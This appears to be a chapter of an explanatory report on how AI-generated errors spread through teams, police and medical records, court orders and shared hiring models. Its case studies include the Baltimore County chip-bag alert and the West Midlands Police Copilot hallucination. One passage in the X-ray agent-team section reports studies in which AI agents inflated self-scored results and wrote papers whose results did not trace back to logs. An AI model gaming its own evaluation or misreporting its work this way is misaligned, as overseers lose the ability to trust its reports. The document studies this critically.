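People also have less reason to check if they expect someone else to take the blame. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a 2026 survey in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible for a serious AI error. Roughly a quarter chose the employee who used the AI, and similar shares chose the employee's manager and the company's risk team. About one in ten blamed the vendor, and another one in ten didn't know. By these figures, two leaders picked at random would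 give the same answer only about one time in five.

The survey asked for opinions and did not measure how carefully people check, but the earlier calculation for the council officer suggests how the two could be connected. With the embarrassment of a missed error valued at £20, a £2 check was worth her while only if more than about 14% of answers were wrong. If she expects a second reviewer to take half the blame, that threshold doubles to about 29%, and the second reviewer can reason in the same way.

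### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

An error can also get through a team after people have caught it. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice and had just finished a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, software that searches images from the school district's cameras for guns, flagged him as possibly armed.

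The software company's monitoring team saw the image first. A company spokesman quoted in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* said the team verified the image and forwarded it because it closely resembled a gun. He blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. Maryland's inspector general for education later concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag itself, had triggered the alert.

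Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and that, within two minutes, two school safety officials and a police officer who worked with them had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. This second human check worked as intended, and under the district's rules the matter should have ended there.

But the alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to the inspector general's findings, which The Baltimore Banner reported. One of them, the school's principal, opened the text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, someone using that view could miss the separate text message about the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that message only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff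 and spoken to the police.

At 7:17, she contacted the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned there. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag.

The report to the police left out the principal's doubt as well as the cancellation. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an account by the technology site Ars Technica, reports that her message to the resource officer said the object "might not" be a weapon. Each person had passed on the alarming part of the message, which also seems the most urgent.

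The four students later sued the school district, the county, the software company and others. They allege that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so anyone who read that rating as the chance of a real gun would have been badly misled. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these claims.

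Accounts of the order of events still differ. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the official timeline, the inspector general's findings and the students' complaint all place it before the police were called. The district also changed its explanation. A spokeswoman first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety office.

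The principal made the mistake, but sending the alert to 15 people made such a mistake more likely. The three reviewers could cancel the alert, yet any recipient who missed the cancellation could still set off a police response. If each recipient had a 0.1% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5%. Adding recipients therefore raises the risk that somebody acts on a false alert, though it also reduces the risk that everybody overlooks a real gun.

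### What colleagues tell each other

In Baltimore County, the missing information was already in writing, but in many teams nobody mentions it. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites classic studies of group decisions, which found that teams tend to discuss what all the members already know and neglect what only one member knows. People may also keep quiet because they fear judgment or because the group has agreed too soon.

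Suppose three council staff meet to approve the letter about parking appeals. One knows that the deadline came from a text generator, and another remembers a resident who appealed successfully after 25 days. Either fact might prompt someone to check the rules. But all three have read the draft, so they discuss its tone, and neither fact comes up. Chen and colleagues argue for a research programme and report no experiment of their own, and the studies they cite here concern groups of people without AI. A machine-written draft could plausibly make the problem worse, because it gives everybody the same thing to talk about.

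Colleagues also pass on their opinions of a system. This effect, known as trust contagion, can make someone rely on software she has never used. In *Enabling Team of Teams*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) had pairs of people carry out a search with two drones. The researchers modelled each person's trust in a drone as depending on direct experience with it and on a teammate's opinion of it, which counted for more if the person trusted the teammate. This model predicted people's trust better than one that left teammates out.

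The earlier formula for perceived reliability shows how an unnoticed error can affect a colleague's trust. It put one officer's estimate at 98% when her software was right 90% of the time. Suppose a new colleague has heard the official figure of 90% and gives it as much weight as 20 answers. The officer now tells him 98%, and he gives her estimate the same weight. His own estimate becomes (18 + 19.6) ÷ 40, or 94%, before he has seen any output. If he then tells her that he also finds the software reliable, she may treat his opinion as new evidence even though it is partly based on hers.

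Distrust can spread in the same way, and it is useful when it is specific. A colleague who hears "It gets appeal deadlines wrong" knows what to check, but one who hears "It's rubbish" might ignore its correct answers as well. Chen and colleagues describe effective teams as having a shared understanding of who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. Such a team would send every answer about appeals to the person who knows the appeal rules, and she could spot errors that her colleagues would have counted as successes.

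### Teams with AI agents

When some team members are AI agents, the messages between them can form a complete record of how an error spread. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) used such a record in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* to study a team at a large X-ray facility in New York State. One scientist directed a group of agents. An agent called Team Lead divided up the work, and specialist agents ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live charts.

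After three experiments, the researchers had a language model identify who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. One participant did all three in only 7% to 13% of corrections. Team Lead introduced 45% to 61% of the errors and caught 41% to 48%, including many of its own.

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught errors that the agents had overlooked. In the third experiment, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and Team Lead confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist saw on a chart that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the program. The agents mostly looked for problems in code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense, so they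 were less likely to miss the same errors.

The scientist made mistakes too, supplying the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten, and Team Lead caught both.

Agents also lose information. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software condenses earlier messages when the space runs out. In the second experiment, Team Lead had less space, and the software condensed its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in each of the other two experiments. The specialist agents had to correct many of Team Lead's statements about their programs. The researchers suggest the lost history may explain these errors, but they could not test this explanation with only three experiments.

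These figures cover only errors that somebody corrected, so they don't show what share of all errors the team caught. The study also involved only one scientist at one facility. The labels are fairly reliable for this kind of work. When Luthra and colleagues counted only the cases that two models from another company confirmed, the share of corrections with at least two participants hardly changed, at 58% to 70%.

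An error that nobody corrects can affect every step that depends on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that this makes long plans especially difficult for agents, because nobody has a correct plan to compare theirs with. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of an error that spoils the final result. The chance of a correct result is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If a second agent checks every step and catches and fixes 70% of errors, that chance rises to 89%. If the second agent catches only 20%, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, the chance is 72%.

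The calculation treats every uncorrected error as fatal. In practice, a later step may fail visibly and lead an agent back to the error, as often happens when software won't run. Errors are more dangerous when the next agent can use a wrong result as easily as a correct one.

Luthra and colleagues cite several studies in which agents checked their own work poorly. Zhong and colleagues asked agents to improve scientific models and found that the agents inflated their results when they could score their own work, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. Kim and colleagues studied papers that advanced agents wrote about open research problems and found that most reported results that did not trace back to the logs. Someone who read only the finished paper would be unlikely to notice. Luo and colleagues found that auditors detected such failures much more effectively when they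 had the full record and the code.

A person who could have stopped an error may also have no time to do so. Leeron Walter, an executive at the employee-monitoring company Teramind, described an employee at a large American retailer who used AI to automate emails to customers. According to Entrepreneur, a mistake in the instructions led the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. That is over 50 a minute, too many for any colleague to read. The story is hard to verify because Walter did not name the retailer, and Walter has an interest in telling it because Teramind sells software for monitoring staff.

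### Remedies for teams

One remedy is for people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. This did not protect the student radiographers from wrong advice, but it can help a team even when it does little for each member. The first answers are less correlated because nobody has seen the advice yet, and the cases where they differ deserve a closer look. Much of that disagreement disappears once everyone has seen the same output.

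The delayed cue in the second drone experiment indirectly supports this idea. In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues also recorded the operators' brain activity before they responded and used it to weight their votes. When the cue was wrong, this weighting raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from 43% to 68%. The result suggests that some operators had registered the correct answer before they followed the machine. A written first answer might preserve some of that information without brain recordings, which would be impractical in most offices.

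The value of recording answers first depends on how much it reduces the correlation between the reviewers' errors. If it made the two council reviewers fully independent, 18 errors would get through instead of 48. At £200 per error, that would save £6,000 over 10,000 outputs, enough to justify up to 60p of extra work on each. The true saving would be smaller, because people make some of the same mistakes even without advice. In the simulated consultations in Madrid, doctors who could not see the assistant's wrong diagnosis still gave it 40% of the time.

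Another remedy is to give reviewers different information. One council reviewer could check the letter against the parking rules, while the other compares it with recent appeals without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. The X-ray team worked roughly like this when the agents read the code and the scientist studied the charts. But the reviewers then have to tell each other what they saw, and groups are bad at that. A manager can help by asking each reviewer to write down, before the meeting, what they looked at and anything they found odd.

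Giving one named person the final decision would settle some of the disagreement that the Wharton survey found. Reviewers would also find it harder to assume that someone else is responsible. Everyone else may then become less careful, so they need specific tasks, such as checking the source of every figure.

Preventing another case like Baltimore County's requires cancellations to reach everyone who received the alert. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that they all see alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators in November.

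The app seems more likely to help than the training. The principal did not see the cancellation because it came as a separate message while she was looking at something else. If the link she opened had shown the alert's current status, "cancelled" would have been on the screen beside the picture. With training, people would still have to remember to look for a second message during what may be the most frightening moment of their career.

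The district could also hold each alert until the reviewers have seen it. In this case, the reviewers would have taken about two minutes and no police would have come. If the gun had been real, that delay could have led to deaths. The district could compromise by alerting only the reviewers at first, then everyone else if the reviewers don't respond within, say, 30 seconds.

None of these changes would reach someone who heard about the alert by phone. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The officers heading to Kenwood were acting on a call from the resource officer, so an update in the app might not have stopped them. Anyone who passes on an alert therefore also has to pass on its cancellation, and the police dispatcher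 could ask the safety office for the alert's status before sending armed officers.

After the students sued, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is too strict, because reviewers can make mistakes, and a principal who sees a real gun in a canceled alert should not ignore it. She needs a quick way to reach the people who canceled it and question their decision. The district's rule that administrators should contact the central office provides one, but it works only if someone answers, and the principal had tried to reach safety staff that evening.

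## How errors enter records and official documents

The report to the police about Taki Allen didn't mention that the alert had been canceled or that the principal had doubts. Documents leave out the same kinds of information, and they last much longer than an alert. A template can mislead people for years after everyone who knew where its contents came from has left.

### From a draft to an accepted fact

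When the council officer sees "21 days" on her screen, she knows that the figure came from a text generator and that she hasn't checked it. She puts the figure in her briefing note but leaves out both facts. The colleague who reads the note sees a statement from someone who works on parking, and the resident who gets the letter sees a statement from the council. The figure becomes more believable at each step, although nobody has checked it.

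None of these people is unusually careless. Writers leave sources and doubts out of a letter because readers want to know the deadline, not how the council found it. Readers normally have good reason to believe a document with a letterhead or signature, since most organisations get most such details right.

Warnings soon disappear as a figure is reused. Suppose the officer had written "to be confirmed" after the figure, and each person who reused it had an 80% chance of keeping those words. The warning would have a 51% chance of surviving three uses and a 33% chance of surviving five. Once someone drops it, it is unlikely to come back, because the next reader doesn't know it existed.

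Errors can enter British police records through facial recognition software, which compares a picture of an unknown person with photographs of people previously held in custody. The software can produce only potential matches. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries. If one of them writes "identified by facial recognition" in a case file, a colleague has no reason to look for more evidence.

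Copying can also make one source look like several. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that any independent source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One source should raise her estimate to 80%, and a second to 94%. If the second source copied the first, her estimate should stay at 80%. A lawyer who finds "21 days" in the briefing note, the template and the neighbouring council's letter may feel sure of the figure, but all three go back to one answer from a text generator.

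### Why corrections fall behind

Once someone checks the parking rules and sees that a council's letter template gives the wrong deadline, correcting the template takes a minute. But the wrong deadline remains in the briefing note, the neighbouring council's copy and the letters already sent to residents. To correct them all, the council first has to know how many copies exist. Even if it knows there are ten, and a correction has an independent 90% chance of reaching each one, the chance of reaching all ten is only 35%.

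Scientific journals have one of the most organised systems for correcting records. They can retract a paper and publish a notice that anyone can look up. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* (2020), Schneider, Ye and colleagues examined how articles cited a paper on a nutritional treatment after a journal retracted it in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 articles whose citations they could analyse, 107 (96%) did not mention the retraction. This was only one paper, and it was retracted for fraud rather than machine error, but council templates and police reports usually have no public notice of errors.

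People can also keep using a false claim after hearing it corrected. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, one of which said that a closet held paint and gas cylinders. A later message said that the closet had been empty. Many participants still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, but they did so less when the correction also gave another cause for the fire. A council that writes "the deadline is 28 days, not 21" therefore has a better chance of correcting the error than one that only withdraws the letter.

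A correction does not undo the decisions people made before it, even if everyone reads and believes it. The council would have to find the residents who gave up on an appeal between the 22nd and the 28th day. It has no list of them, because people don't tell the council when they decide not to appeal. It could offer a late appeal to everyone who received the letter, but that would mean contacting many people who had lost nothing.

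### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had recommended that Maccabi supporters get no tickets, and on 16 October the safety advisory group that the city council convenes for events decided to follow that recommendation. The prime minister publicly called the decision wrong, and two official inquiries later examined what the police had told the group.

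One inquiry produced *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary. MPs conducted the other and published their findings as the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

The error that made the headlines was in a written report that the police gave the group on 24 October. The police wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but that match never took place. Someone at the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

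Several people could have stopped the error, which anyone would have found by checking a list of West Ham's past matches. The silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics for the match, prepared the report, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating information, but Cooke found that not all of the material had passed through it, and that the officer responsible for intelligence on the match had no part in preparing the report. The chair of the advisory group had specifically asked for information robust enough to justify the weight people might give it.

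Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report. Apart from the invented match, they all concerned Maccabi's visit to Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder around a match against Ajax.

| Claim in the report of 24 October | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
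| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
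| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Seven of the eight errors make the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse than it was. If each of the seven had been as likely to play the disorder down as to exaggerate it, the chance of all seven exaggerating it would be 1 in 128. This is only a rough guide, because the list was not exhaustive and the errors probably had shared causes, but it suggests more than random carelessness. The remaining error is about the match, and the quoted sentence doesn't describe how the fans behaved. It is the easiest of the eight to disprove and perhaps the least important.

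A record can lose its source without AI, as happened with the number of Dutch officers deployed for the Amsterdam match. West Midlands officers discussed the match with Dutch commanders in a video meeting on 1 October, which nobody recorded. The force's representative took notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. The force's records and a letter of 10 October put the Dutch deployment at about 2,000 officers, but the written report two weeks later put it at 5,000. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 in the meeting as the number they understood had been deployed in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the figure as a "professional assumption". Someone may have attached the Paris number to the wrong city, but this is hard to confirm without the original notes.

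### What caused the ban

The group decided to ban the fans on 16 October, after two oral briefings. The invented match appeared in the report eight days later, so it was not what persuaded the group. Cooke reviewed recordings of both briefings. The first, on 7 October, contained no material inaccuracies except a discrepancy about how many flags people had burned. The second, on 16 October, contained none of the inaccuracies that the force put in writing.

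However, other false claims had reached the group's chair before the decision. On 9 October, the chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. The gold commander, who was in overall charge, replied the next day with a letter that exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee reports that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search, but does not specify which claims. The chair therefore had AI-generated material about Amsterdam six days before the ban, but that material did not include the match.

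Cooke adds that the inaccuracies "would of course have been" in the gold and silver commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend. This inference is reasonable for the claims in the letter, which the gold commander had written less than a week before. It is weaker for the match, because neither inquiry gives the date of the search that produced it.

Cooke's main explanation, which the committee accepted, is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Suppose officers collect ten false claims that fit their view of a group of fans and ten that contradict it. If they catch 20% of the errors that fit and 80% of those that don't, eight that fit and two that don't will remain. The finished report will strongly favour their view, even though the original errors were evenly split. On this account, officers accepted Copilot's output mainly because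 it fit their view, so a force without Copilot could have made a similar mistake with rumours or old news stories.

The police also had real reasons for concern. In September, they had received intelligence of a call among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match, and they remembered serious disorder involving supporters of Legia Warsaw in 2023. But the committee concludes that the force's assessment of events in Amsterdam tipped the decision from managing the away fans to excluding them. It also could not rule out that political pressure had played a part. It is therefore unclear whether the police would have recommended a ban if they had described events in Amsterdam accurately.

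The advisory group also failed as a check. The committee found that the group challenged the police too little, even though what happened in Amsterdam was on public record. The group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. By then, the police had a decision to defend, which made it harder to gather evidence with an open mind.

### How the error spread and who corrected it

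The claims in the written report soon spread further. Somebody leaked the report to the media, and one officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on it. On 21 November, the force wrote to the committee that between 500 and 600 fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, had also received the force's information about Amsterdam and at first raised no concerns. On 1 December, he told MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, but in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch official report that contradicted that intelligence.

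Journalists checked the claims with their supposed source, which the force had not done. On 23 November, The Sunday Times reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account. Cooke points out that the force had drawn on several sources, so a claim the Dutch police didn't recognise was not necessarily false. But the newspaper's questions led people to examine each claim separately, and many did not hold up.

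The source of the invented match took longer to establish. On 1 December, Guildford told the committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had found it with AI. He told the inspectors that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report. On 6 January, he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, apologised, and said he had honestly believed his earlier statements.

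The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the people involved had not initially told him. But someone had disclosed it within the force by 6 January, so the committee thought he should have known. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had already asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The invented match had passed easily from a search to the top of the force, where leaders were not told as readily that AI had invented it. If the report had given a source for each statement, he could have looked up the answer in December.

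*AI under the radar*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the Home Secretary said in January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and that he announced his retirement two days later. The article also reports that Cooke found Guildford himself had used AI to compile inaccurate intelligence. Cooke's letter contains no such finding, and the committee concluded that Guildford did not know about Copilot when he gave evidence.

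The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), also made the order of events unclear. It wrote in August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans, although the group had made that decision eight days earlier. The IOPC might have meant the group's later reconsideration, but someone who read only its statement would conclude that the invented match helped cause the ban.

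The IOPC's investigation was still open at that point. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. Three were under investigation for possible gross misconduct, the most serious category. They were Guildford, a staff member, and a senior officer who led the work on the briefing. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The other two were senior officers under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC stresses that these notices do not mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

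### A false diagnosis in a patient's record

A medical record can cause trouble faster than a police report, because other parts of the health service routinely act on it. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a healthy young man in London had been invited to a diabetes screening because his record wrongly listed him as diabetic. His doctor's practice had used Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, to help summarise a document about him. He had seen doctors about tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, along with the drugs he was supposedly taking for the diabetes. It also gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

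An NHS representative told Fortune that a member of staff had noticed the summary was wrong and corrected it, but then became distracted and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off human error. That is a fair description of the last step, but the tool had written the false diagnosis.

The checker therefore noticed the error, but the correction was not saved. The simple calculation of surviving errors counts an error as caught once a checker notices it, so it underestimates how many survive. If a checker notices 95% of errors but fails to save 5% of the corrections, about 10% of errors get through instead of 5%. Software could reduce this risk by keeping an AI draft out of the record until someone approves a particular version, and by showing that person the exact text that will be entered.

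The patient caught the error because he received an unexpected letter and knew he was healthy. An older man who had been feeling tired might have believed the letter and gone to the appointment. If the summary had instead recorded a vaccination that the patient never had, the practice would not have invited him for one, and the error could have gone unnoticed.

Article 19 of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, requires an organisation that corrects someone's personal data to tell everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A practice that corrected the man's diagnosis would have to tell a separate screening service it had shared the diagnosis with. The law does not cover a wrong appeal deadline or a false account of a crowd, because neither is information about an identifiable person.

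### Invented cases in court

An invented case can end up in a judge's order, as happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce dispute in the American state of Georgia. Courts should be good at catching invented sources, because lawyers have to name the exact cases they rely on, anyone with access to a legal database can look them up, and the other side has a strong reason to do so.

A wife asked a trial court to reopen her divorce. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. In many American courts, the winning side's lawyer drafts the order and the judge signs it. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted this one. The wife pointed out the problem when she appealed, and the husband's lawyer replied with a brief that cited 15 cases, of which 11 were invented or did not support the argument. One of the invented cases was cited to support a request for legal fees.

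In June 2025, Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out the order, which cited invented cases, sent the case back to the trial court and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer. The court thought the irregularities suggested the use of generative AI. The judge had signed the draft without catching the error, which the opposing party later found. If the wife had been unable to afford an appeal, the order would probably have stood. A lawyer who later found one of the invented cases in it might have taken the judge's signature as proof that the case was real.

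A judge's own staff can also introduce errors. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told Senator Chuck Grassley that members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help prepare orders that the judges had since withdrawn. Each court issued the draft before the usual review, and lawyers in the case noticed the errors.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly false citations. It contained more than 500 decisions by November 2025, and courts have continued to report new ones. Like the AI Incident Database, it omits errors that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how many invented cases remain in orders that nobody appealed.

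The same risk applies to evidence that police prepare with AI. Rachel Watson, the head of the IOPC, has warned that misuse of AI could inadvertently cause trials to collapse (Luck, *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*). A defence lawyer who finds one invented detail in a police document has good grounds to question the rest. That protects the defendant, but it may also ruin a sound prosecution based on mostly accurate evidence.

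In the London and Georgia cases, the error reached someone who had the knowledge to recognise it and a reason to object. In the Birmingham case, the Dutch police had the knowledge but apparently did not see the account of their own operation before the group received it. The force could have emailed them the paragraphs about Amsterdam and asked for corrections. In perhaps half an hour, the Dutch police could have corrected most of the seven errors about Amsterdam. They would not have noticed the invented match, because finding it required checking a list of past matches.

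### Keeping the source with the claim

In September 2026, the inspectorate published its final report on police and safety advisory groups. The report makes 37 recommendations, according to Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events*, and is mainly about crowd safety. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes the recommendations on AI. The report recommends that the College of Policing, which sets standards for the profession, update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI. It also recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence or risk assessment that staff prepare with AI's help. New guidance for advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, should ask members to declare where they have used AI and to treat its output as always needing human verification.

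A declaration would help because a reader who knows that a sentence came from Copilot can decide to check it. But people can declare AI only if they know they have used it. Solicitors Journal points out that an ordinary Google search can now return a summary written by AI, and that Microsoft has built Copilot into its web browser. Someone who truthfully says "I found it on Google" may still be passing on a hallucination. A more reliable rule would be to name the page or document that supports each claim, whatever tool the writer used to find it, which nobody could have done for the West Ham match.

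The demand for human verification also needs to be more specific. At least one senior person approved the police report, so in a weak sense humans had verified it. A useful check compares each claim with its source and records the source. If a report contains 40 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, that adds three hours and 20 minutes of work. This would be excessive for a routine email, but well worth doing for a match that cost about £2 million to police even without away fans.

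West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional. If staff obey the ban, it should prevent another invented match, and it is easier to explain than a list of permitted uses. But Copilot was already unauthorised when someone used it for the report. The ban also doesn't address discarded notes or officers who accept whatever fits their view.

Strict punishment could make sources even harder to trace. A staff member who may lose his job for using Copilot has a reason not to mention it, and if he keeps quiet, colleagues will take his findings for ordinary research. The IOPC has warned police chiefs that officers who believe they are doing the right thing could be investigated because they don't know what their force allows. At the time, it was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI and knew of others that forces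 were handling themselves. A force could reduce the incentive to hide AI use by being lenient with staff who disclose it promptly and reserving the harshest penalties for those who conceal where a claim came from.

Documents can also be easier to correct if they don't each keep their own copy of a fact. The council could store the appeal deadline in one place, with a link to the rule and the date someone last checked it, and have every template take the figure from there. One correction would then fix all future letters. But a mistake in that entry would put the wrong deadline in every new letter, and letters that residents had already received would still give them 21 days.

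## How one fault affects many organisations at once and returns as data

When organisations use the same model or vendor, or models trained on the same data, the shared system may make fewer errors than each organisation would alone, but its errors reach all of them at the same time. A council accepts much the same trade-off when it keeps its appeal deadline in one place.

### Rejected by everyone

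Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If they make these mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all follow the same model, the chance is one in ten.

If 1,000 good applicants apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, there are 500 wrong rejections whether or not the employers share a model. When the employers make mistakes independently, these rejections fall on about 410 people, nearly all of whom get another offer, whereas with a shared model they fall on the same 100 people, who get no offers. No employer would notice the difference, because each one wrongly rejects 10% in both cases.

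Real employers are somewhere in between, because even recruiters who never speak to each other read the same CVs and may share the same prejudices. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often separate commercial systems fail on the same case. It used an audit that ran products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven standard datasets, with three competing products for each task. The table shows four of the datasets. The "expected" column gives the share of cases that all three products would get wrong if their errors were independent, calculated by multiplying their error rates.

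| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three products | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On all eleven datasets, the three products failed together more often than independent products would. This may be because some cases are harder than others. Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling a random sample of the faces that all three products got wrong, so those faces were at least not hard for people. Some of the datasets' labels may also be wrong, in which case three correct answers would count as a joint failure. This is a particular worry with facial emotion, where critics dispute the task itself.

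Product improvements did little for the people whom every product failed. When a product improved from one year to the next, 27% of its earlier errors were on cases that both competitors also got wrong, but these cases made up only about 10% of the errors it fixed. Amazon's product corrected 303 errors on the WAIMAI texts between 2020 and 2021, all on texts that at least one competitor had already got right.

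The researchers tested real products on standard datasets, so the results don't show how many customers the products failed. They also don't show that people are less likely to share the same errors. In a comparison of skin-disease diagnoses, dermatologists were more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong together. However, the models tended to succeed or fail together more on darker skin, while the dermatologists showed no such difference.

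### How a more accurate shared ranking can lead to worse hires

A shared model can lead to worse hires overall, which would remove one reason to accept some of these rejections. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model in which two firms each hire one person. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose judgement is independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from a software vendor. The software is more accurate, but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

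Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 points to whoever hires them. Each firm's recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the software does so 60% of the time. Under one of the standard ranking models in the paper, each firm can expect the following number of points:

| A firm's choice | If the other firm uses its recruiters | If the other firm uses the software |
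|---|---|---|
| Own recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Software | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The software gives a firm more points whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and get 1.236 points each, less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had kept their recruiters. Both firms miss the best candidate whenever the shared software ranks her last, which happens 12.7% of the time. They both miss her only 11.6% of the time with separate recruiters, because one firm's recruiters may recognise her when the other's do not.

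Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different candidates at the top, the top candidate on each list is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that hires second then does better with a new, independent ranking than by taking the next name on its competitor's list. The other condition is that this firm does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, since that leaves better candidates behind.

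If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate software that both firms would choose even though it leaves them worse off overall. This happens only when the software's advantage is small. In the example, both firms buy the software and end up worse off only if it puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm would do better to keep its recruiters, and above it, both do better by sharing the software.

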